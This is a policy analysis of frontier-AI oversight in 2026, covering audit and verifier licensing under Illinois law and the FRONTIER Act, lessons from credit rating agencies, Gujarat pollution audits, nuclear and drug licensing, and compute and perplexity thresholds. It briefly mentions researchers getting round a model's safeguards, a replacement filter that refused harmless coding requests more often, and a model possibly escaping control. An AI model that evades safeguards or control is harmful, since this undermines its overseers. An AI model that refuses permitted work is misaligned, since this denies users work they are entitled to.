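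No state body licenses the auditors. They must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although the field has had little time to develop any. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary. Levi and colleagues note that the developer also sends the report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that hides an incident.

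### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have gone further than Illinois. Its independent verification organizations would have checked every six months both whether large developers obeyed the law and whether their safeguards were adequate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of CAISI would license these organizations, receive their reports and order extra audits when needed.

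The draft would also have given CAISI the legal basis it lacks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress set aside in 2024, and pay above the normal civil service scale. CAISI could also have charged fees to developers and to the verifiers it licensed, which would have given it a financial interest in the licensing scheme.

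In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents it as part of the earlier framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pressing in August for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

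The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the licensed verifiers and the six-month interval, but only for "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Smaller developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI would need only a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a licence. The bill drops the draft's expiry date for audits. It also gives the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and leaves CAISI out, so the Commerce Secretary could still close the testing institute at will.

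A very large developer would choose its own licensed verifier. The bill doesn't specify who pays, but the developer presumably would, under conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary has yet to write. The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is an improvement on Illinois because the developer couldn't soften the report before the Under Secretary saw it. State attorneys general could also request the reports, and the public would get a summary and a redacted copy. But the reports from yearly compliance audits would go to the developer first, and the developer could restrict the auditor's note-taking.

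Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own rules. Much of the evidence about benefits would come from the developer, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree, so a developer would have good reason to look for a sympathetic one.

The bill guards against that in two ways. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to fall short, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, which supports such verifiers, welcomes the combination of competing verifiers and licences the government can revoke. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but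 argues that it still lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

Another provision would weaken a licensed verifier's incentive to work carefully, by making it immune from almost any lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few firms might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the immunity would also make the licence more valuable, and losing it would be the main penalty for careless work.

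The six-monthly assessments could also fail to start. The duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence, so an administration that disliked the scheme could block it by licensing no verifiers.

### How official status protected the credit rating agencies

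Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They first sold their opinions to investors, who could stop buying if the opinions were poor. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy says that from then on the agencies sold "regulatory licenses", because a borrower needed a good rating to sell bonds to certain buyers, even if those buyers learned nothing from it.

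In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of nationally recognised credit rating agencies whose ratings it would accept under its own rules. The SEC admitted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch immediately, but published no clear criteria for other agencies. According to the economist Lawrence J. White, it admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000. In the mid-2000s, Moody's operating profit was more than half of its revenue.

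The agencies had meanwhile started charging the borrowers they rated, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap to test whether charging borrowers affected ratings. Between those dates, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the quality of borrowers can't easily explain the result.

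Congress opened the official category of credit rating agencies to more firms in 2006, but the three largest agencies still issue about 95% of outstanding ratings. After the financial crisis, Congress tried again with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required regulators to stop relying on ratings and removed an exemption that had shielded the agencies from some lawsuits. The agencies responded by refusing to let borrowers use their ratings in offering documents. SEC rules required those documents to include a rating for bonds backed by loans, so issuance of those bonds began to stall. The SEC waived the requirement within days and later extended the waiver indefinitely.

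The Senate had also voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, so that borrowers could no longer choose their own. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never set up the system. This episode fits the definition of entrenchment well, because the agencies had failed badly at the task that justified their status, yet the rules depended on them so heavily that they could resist reform by withholding their work.

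An AI verifier's approval could gain the same kind of power if insurers, government buyers and foreign regulators began to require it. Congress could limit that risk by using the assessments only to find and fix dangers, not as a condition for other permissions.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the idea behind the Senate's proposed board. Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The auditors needed a licence, but each factory chose and paid its own. Many factories paid less than it would cost to measure pollution carefully.

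Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover proper measurement.
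- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a factory had complied. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than better auditors.

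Because the experiment was randomized, it is strong evidence about the package as a whole, but it can't show how much each change contributed. It also shows that licensing alone doesn't prevent misreporting, since every auditor who misreported under the old system had a licence. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors for its regular audits in 2015.

### Which safeguards the AI proposals contain

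Neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill would break the link between the developer's choice and the auditor's income.

| | Gujarat trial | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Random draw | Developer | Developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | Central fund, flat fee | Developer | Presumably the developer |
| Back-checks | Random sample of readings | None specified | Only if the Under Secretary orders one |
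| Entry to the trade | State licence | No licence | Federal licence |

Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest change. Illinois already divides its running costs among large developers, and it could collect the auditors' fees in the same way. The federal bill would also let the Under Secretary charge developers, but only enough to run the register of companies. Auditors who depend on an agency for money may try to please it, however, and a hostile government could cut their funding. A fee fixed by statute and collected automatically would reduce both risks.

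Random assignment is harder with so few companies. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors, while only a handful of organisations can currently test a frontier model well, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. A regulator could allow for this by randomly assigning qualified verifiers to developers for terms of about three years. If six developers shared three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients and couldn't lose either by being strict. Fixed terms would also interrupt the long relationships that make collusion easier in Martimort's model.

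The federal bill comes closest to Gujarat's back-checks, but the Under Secretary could go years without ordering one, and the original verifier might carry it out. Requiring a different body to repeat a random tenth of the tests would be much stronger. Repetition works best for tests with a definite result, such as whether a model can break into a given computer system. It would help less with the overall judgment that benefits outweigh risks, because two careful verifiers may disagree.

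Open entry matters most for preventing entrenchment, but the other safeguards can make it harder to achieve. Random assignment and a flat fee guarantee each verifier a share of the work without having to win customers. If a careful assessment costs $4 million and the fee is $5 million, a verifier that assesses two clients twice a year collects $4 million a year above its costs, which gives it a strong reason to oppose new licences. The regulator would need to lower the fee as costs fell and admit any applicant that met a published standard. The rating agencies had neither random assignment nor open entry, since their clients could take their business elsewhere and their regulator kept out competitors.

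The FRONTIER Act has no published limit on the number of verifiers. It would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers have licences, what keeps others out and how independent the licensed ones are. The SEC decided which credit rating agencies to recognise for three decades before Congress wrote rules for admission. Yearly reports could help Congress notice a closed market much sooner, although it would still have to act against the firms that had profited from it.

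## Licensing and approval before release

The FRONTIER Act would license the bodies that check frontier models. Licensing the models themselves would put far more money at stake, because a developer without permission could not sell its main product. No American statute requires such permission, but in the summer of 2026 the federal government held back the release of new models from two developers, and many observers concluded that the country now had a licensing regime in practice.

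### Why a licence is harder to remove than a disclosure duty

A licensing requirement can keep competitors out of a market, whereas a disclosure duty adds to a company's costs but leaves competitors free to enter. Licence holders therefore have a reason to defend the requirement. The firms it excludes have a reason to oppose it but, as Olson noted, seldom organise.

Gordon Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) explains why holders keep defending a licence that no longer makes them rich. Suppose a city issues a fixed number of taxi licences, and each adds $100,000 a year to its owner's income. If investors expect a 10% return, a licence will sell for about $1 million. The first owner, who got the licence free, keeps that gain when he sells. The second owner pays $1 million and earns only an ordinary return, but would lose the whole sum if the city stopped limiting licences. New York's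 taxi licences sold for more than $1 million in 2014. The city never abolished them, but their price then collapsed because Uber's drivers didn't need one.

A company could fall into Tullock's trap even though it probably couldn't sell its permission to release an AI model. If it had spent $500 million on laboratories and staff to meet the licensing standard, it would not want Congress to let rivals release models without spending as much.

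Licensing also gives officials bargaining power, because they can delay a release. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $20 million a day. A thirty-day delay could cost it $600 million, so it would accept almost any condition that cost less, such as giving the agency free computing time or making a promise about future models. Officials could seek these conditions even if they aren't in the law. Officials who only receive reports have much less bargaining power.

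### What happened to occupational licences

Occupational licensing is the longest record of how licences spread and how rarely they disappear. About 5% of American workers needed a state licence in the early 1950s, and more than a fifth do now. Public safety and private advantage both helped licences spread. Nicholas Carollo, Jason Hicks and colleagues traced the adoption of these laws from 1870 to 2020 in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*. States licensed an occupation earlier, and more of them licensed it, if its work could plausibly harm customers. A state was also significantly more likely to license an occupation after its members had formed a professional association there. Among occupations that states regulated before 1940, licensing came earlier where practitioners probably faced more competition.

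*Too Many Licenses?* (2022), from the Institute for Justice, examines "sunrise reviews", in which state officials study a proposed licence before legislators vote on it. Some states require these reviews. In nearly 500 of them from 15 states, more than four-fifths of the requests for a licence came from within the occupation, and the reviewers declined to recommend one about 80% of the time. The institute is a libertarian law firm that campaigns against licensing, so it has a clear interest in this result, but the reviewers were state officials with no obvious reason to share its views.

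States hardly ever remove an occupational licence once they have created it. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (2015), by Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, found only eight repeals in 40 years. Half of them led to attempts to bring the licence back. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013.

Licences are rarely repealed, which could be because licence holders can block change or because most licences are useful. A campaign to restore a licence can also have good reasons behind it. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home there, and the next year the legislature brought licensing back. The sunrise reviews are better evidence of entrenchment than the count of repeals, because they suggest that the public case for many proposed licences was weak.

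Unlike barbers, frontier developers are few and rich, so they could organise to defend a licence almost immediately. But blocking a popular AI model would make national news, while few voters notice a barber's licence, which mainly keeps out other barbers.

### Nuclear power

Licence holders do not always benefit when a licensor becomes rigid, as the history of American nuclear regulation shows. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. By the early 1970s critics accused it of going easy on the industry it was supposed to promote, and some of its own experts doubted its emergency cooling standards. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over safety, and a new research agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion.

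Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have mostly complained that it is too cautious. Among reactors whose developers first applied after the NRC opened, the first to enter commercial service was one of two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing a single application for design approval.

NRC officials had reasons for caution unrelated to favours from industry. They would face blame from Congress for an accident but little blame from anyone if a reactor went unbuilt. The NRC also charged applicants by the hour and recovered most of its budget from fees, so a long review cost the applicant more than it cost the agency.

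It is much less clear how far the NRC caused the industry's decline. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, including those ordered before the NRC opened, and then ordered no more for decades. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the oil crisis, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. Regulation also added to costs, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the NRC demanded changes to plants already under construction.

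Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues broke down the rise in American nuclear construction costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). "Soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants were far less productive than the industry had expected. Some supervision may be a response to regulation, so the effects of the two on cost are hard to separate completely.

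Comparisons between countries also suggest that regulation wasn't the only cause of rising nuclear construction costs in the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea. South Korea built similar reactors repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different designs. The paper's figures leave out interest, which can be a large part of the cost of a delayed plant.

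The NRC did not shield the companies it licensed from competition the way the Civil Aeronautics Board shielded airlines. It controlled who could build a reactor but not who could sell electricity, so the owners of existing reactors still had to compete with gas, wind and solar power. Owners closed about a dozen reactors between 2013 and 2022, many of them because the reactors were losing money. The industry's trade association lobbied to change the NRC. The NRC seems to have been rigid without creating much rent for licence holders, and it proved fairly easy to attack once politicians wanted more nuclear power.

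In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 13 in the House. It cut fees for advanced reactors and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. NRC staff then reviewed the safety of TerraPower's new type of reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, well ahead of schedule. The commission approved the reactor's construction in March 2026.

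Faster reviews are not erosion if they are equally careful. But Trump also reduced the commission's independence in June 2025 by dismissing one of its five commissioners. In January 2026 the broadcaster NPR reported that the Department of Energy, which was overseeing a separate programme of experimental reactors, had loosened its safety rules and shared the new ones with companies but not the public. In less than two years, the main danger in nuclear regulation had shifted from excessive caution towards erosion.

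### The American sequence in 2026

The White House began with a voluntary scheme for AI. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that an early draft gave the government 90 days of access to a new model. Officials cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after technology leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected. One fear was that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump privately signed a scaled-back version on June 2, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

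The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

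Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict a new model that Anthropic had released on June 9. Anthropic had released two versions, Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected cybersecurity organisations. The department used export controls, which it normally applies to goods such as advanced chips, to bar all foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the ban covered people inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

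The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintains that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that the technique exposed none of the unusual hacking abilities that had worried officials. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

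On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power. *Fable is Back* (Alberto) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments.

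OpenAI agreed to restrict a release before anyone ordered it to. On June 26 it offered its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI called this process voluntary but objected to making it permanent. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

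The administration completed the voluntary framework at the end of July but did not publish it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for a copy on September 1. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found. The records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still clearing partners well after the two disputed releases.

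### How critics and defenders read it

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, predicted that the June order would lead to involuntary licensing. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball objects most to the lack of known requirements and suspects that even the administration doesn't know what would satisfy it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this version arbitrary because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Some conservatives dislike the order for a different reason. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) asks how much technical judgment a republic should leave to its security agencies.

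The administration argues that the threat is new and the scheme is light. BGR calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point", and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the June order. The interruptions lasted only about 18 days for Fable and 12 for the broad release of GPT-5.6. Officials had reason to worry about models that could find and exploit software flaws, since Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to selected users. The Center for American Progress opposes the present system but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

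The critics are right that this was more than a voluntary scheme. Anthropic needed the government's permission because the June 12 order imposed a licence requirement under export law. OpenAI could have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Still, two cases in one month don't establish that every frontier model now needs approval, and outsiders can't tell whether that is so because of the secrecy.

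### Who would an unwritten system entrench?

An unwritten system could entrench the leading developers, because start-ups can't prepare for tests they haven't seen. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading developers can gain more from shaping official discretion than from a comprehensive law, as long as they keep their access to the White House. The June order tells officials to design the framework with AI developers and names no other outside group. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

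But the developers' behaviour doesn't suggest that they see the present system as a privilege. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a written process in place of case-by-case review. The framework may also burden the leaders more than their cheaper rivals, since *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that it would exempt open models altogether. The trusted partners may have more to lose than the developers if the system changes, because early access lets them repair their systems or build products before their competitors can.

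Agencies could also become attached to the system. The NSA decides which models are covered, and security officials see them before almost anyone else. Tillipman expects government purchasing to make the arrangement last. Officials choosing between suppliers may first treat participation as an advantage and later as a condition of the contract. FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud computing, similarly began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services and then became law. If AI review followed the same path, contractors and agencies would build their procedures around a classified standard that few outsiders could question.

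The president's allies could gain most quickly, because nobody has to change a rule to favour them. Officials who approve customers one at a time can help a friendly company or delay a hostile one without giving a public reason. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The label was a separate action from the June export controls, and the ruling doesn't prove that those controls were also retaliation. OpenAI's experience is some evidence against simple favouritism, because the government delayed its model too, even though the company's president and his wife had given $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump.

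For now the system mainly strengthens the White House. It has little of the support that made older licences durable, because companies can't safely invest in meeting requirements that officials may change at short notice, and a new president could abandon the practice without asking Congress. But because the rules and the reasons for them are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a rule has outlasted its reason, which would be the best evidence of entrenchment. The risk of lasting entrenchment would rise if Congress or government buyers adopted the framework as it stands and gave its first participants a permanent advantage.

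### The case for licensing

Licensing can stop a dangerous model before it causes harm, while fines and lawsuits come afterwards. Early prevention matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them once they are released. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues suggested licensing as one option for the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute requires the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

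The case for requiring approval before release depends on how well reviewers can recognise a dangerous model. Suppose a review delays each model by a month, costing the public $1 billion in lost benefits, and one model in 200 would cause $500 billion of damage if released without review. The expected damage is then $2.5 billion per model. The review is worth the delay if it catches half of the dangerous models, which prevents $1.25 billion of expected damage, but not if it catches only a quarter, which prevents $625 million. A weak test can also do harm by making an unsafe model look officially safe.

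A licensing law could avoid much of the entrenchment found in older regimes. It could admit any developer that met a published standard, without limiting their number or asking whether the market needed another company, a test that kept newcomers out of trucking. It could also let a model go on sale if officials had not shown a specific danger by a short deadline. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule the president.

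Congress could also avoid requiring approval for each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models. This would give officials fewer chances to bargain over each release, but they might also be slower to stop a single dangerous model from an otherwise careful company.

### What drug approval can teach

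Advocates of licensing often propose an "FDA for AI", modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress first required makers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required them to show that new drugs worked.

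This history mainly shows that requiring approval produces evidence companies would not otherwise collect. After 1962 the FDA had experts re-examine more than 3,000 products that it had approved only for safety, and found that roughly 30% were ineffective for their intended uses. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years without discovering this. AI developers already test their own models, but a licensor could require tests they would rather skip and could compare the results across companies.

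The harm from requiring drug approval is harder to measure. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law. Later research found that drug innovation had also declined in Britain, though by less, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall. Even a partial effect is a warning for AI, because patients never see the treatments that a cautious regulator prevents, so they can't complain about missing them.

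Drug approval also shows that a demanding licence need not close a market permanently. Since 1984, makers of generic drugs in the United States have only had to show that their product is equivalent to one already on sale, and generics now account for about nine in ten American prescriptions. An AI regulator could similarly offer quick approval for models no more capable than those already available. It would have to consider each model's safeguards, since equally capable models may differ in how easy they are to misuse.

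The comparison is much weaker as a guide to judging whether a model is safe. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A drug is a fixed substance, while a developer can retrain a model after approval and its users can connect it to new tools. A drug trial can estimate how often a known side effect occurs, but nobody can reliably estimate how often a new model would cause a catastrophe. Harm from a drug mostly falls on the patients who take it, whereas a model can help one person attack millions. Several companies may contribute to a finished AI product, so it isn't always clear who should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they want regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests first.

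AI models also differ from drugs in when they need review. An untested drug in a laboratory poses little danger to the public, but a developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it. A review only at public release would come too late if the model escaped control or a thief copied it during those months.

The release of GPT-5.6 to 20 companies before everyone else somewhat resembled an early drug trial. But a company testing a drug has to specify in advance what it will measure and give the FDA the results. The administration has not told the public what it wanted to learn from those companies, or what result would have kept the model off the market.

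## Limits on computing power and chips

Legislators who want to audit or license frontier models first have to decide which models the rules will cover. Most have used the amount of computation that goes into training, because a company can estimate it in advance, when there is no model to test yet. The United States also restricts foreign sales of the chips that do the computing. The compute thresholds haven't changed since officials set them in 2023, but the chip controls have changed almost every year.

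### How developers count training computation

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a standard model performs about six operations per token for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It needs two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct itself. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore

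C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26.

A developer can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, they perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

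Both thresholds reflect the size of the largest models in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. The Biden administration set its figure about five times higher, so that the reporting duty would cover the next generation of models. EU negotiators chose a lower figure to cover the most capable models already on sale. Neither figure was based on evidence that models become dangerous at that size. Biden's order presented its figure as a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition.

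The EU's threshold is easier to change than California's, because the Commission can amend it without a new law, while California's legislature would have to amend the statute. The EU's threshold also creates only a presumption that a model is risky, which the developer can contest.

### How a fixed number goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r every year, a capability that once took C operations takes C / r^t after t years. With a threefold fall each year, the computation needed for a model that once took 10^26 operations would drop below the EU's threshold after just over two years. After four years it would be 10^26 / 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, so a developer could build an equally capable model while staying well below both thresholds.

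Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

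| Estimate | Yearly fall | What 10^26 becomes after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Even these rates may now be too low. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting unseen text after pretraining. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. This acceleration doesn't directly give a value for r, because larger training runs also reduce the error. OpenAI also measured the error on a small dataset, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. But if better methods explain much of the change,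 the central estimate from 2024 is out of date.

The thresholds are also becoming too broad, because companies keep building bigger models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number, about 15 new models a year. A moving threshold would keep the law focused on the frontier, but it would also release older kinds of model from oversight as the frontier advanced, even if they could still help someone make a biological weapon.

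### Who gains from the number

Leaving the threshold alone mainly helps developers of efficient models, who can match last year's best models without crossing it. Lowering it would help the largest companies, which exceed it anyway, because the law would cover more of their rivals. It would also bring auditors more customers. Raising it would help companies that are just above it. Any company near the threshold can also avoid the duties by planning a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations.

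The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft of June 2026 would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties, which the state laws apply to developers of any size. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not extend those duties to a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

Nobody has fought very hard over the computing threshold so far, probably because too little depends on it. If compliance costs a developer $2 million a year, a $30 million campaign to move the threshold would take fifteen years to pay for itself. But if crossing the threshold meant waiting for a licence, and each day of delay cost $20 million, the campaign would pay for itself by avoiding a day and a half of delay. Legislators should therefore decide how the threshold will change before they attach a licence to it.

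### The proposal to limit perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. Lower values are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

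According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. He said a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed such limits on November 30, with safeguards required before each step up.

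More efficient training methods let a company reach the same perplexity with less computation, so a compute threshold becomes outdated in a way that a perplexity limit would not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one commentator who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. As an example of what the measure misses, Lorica (2026), in *The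 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss, another name for log-perplexity, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company could game a perplexity limit. The company could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Because the model would give any token containing that letter a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require reading the company's training code and data.

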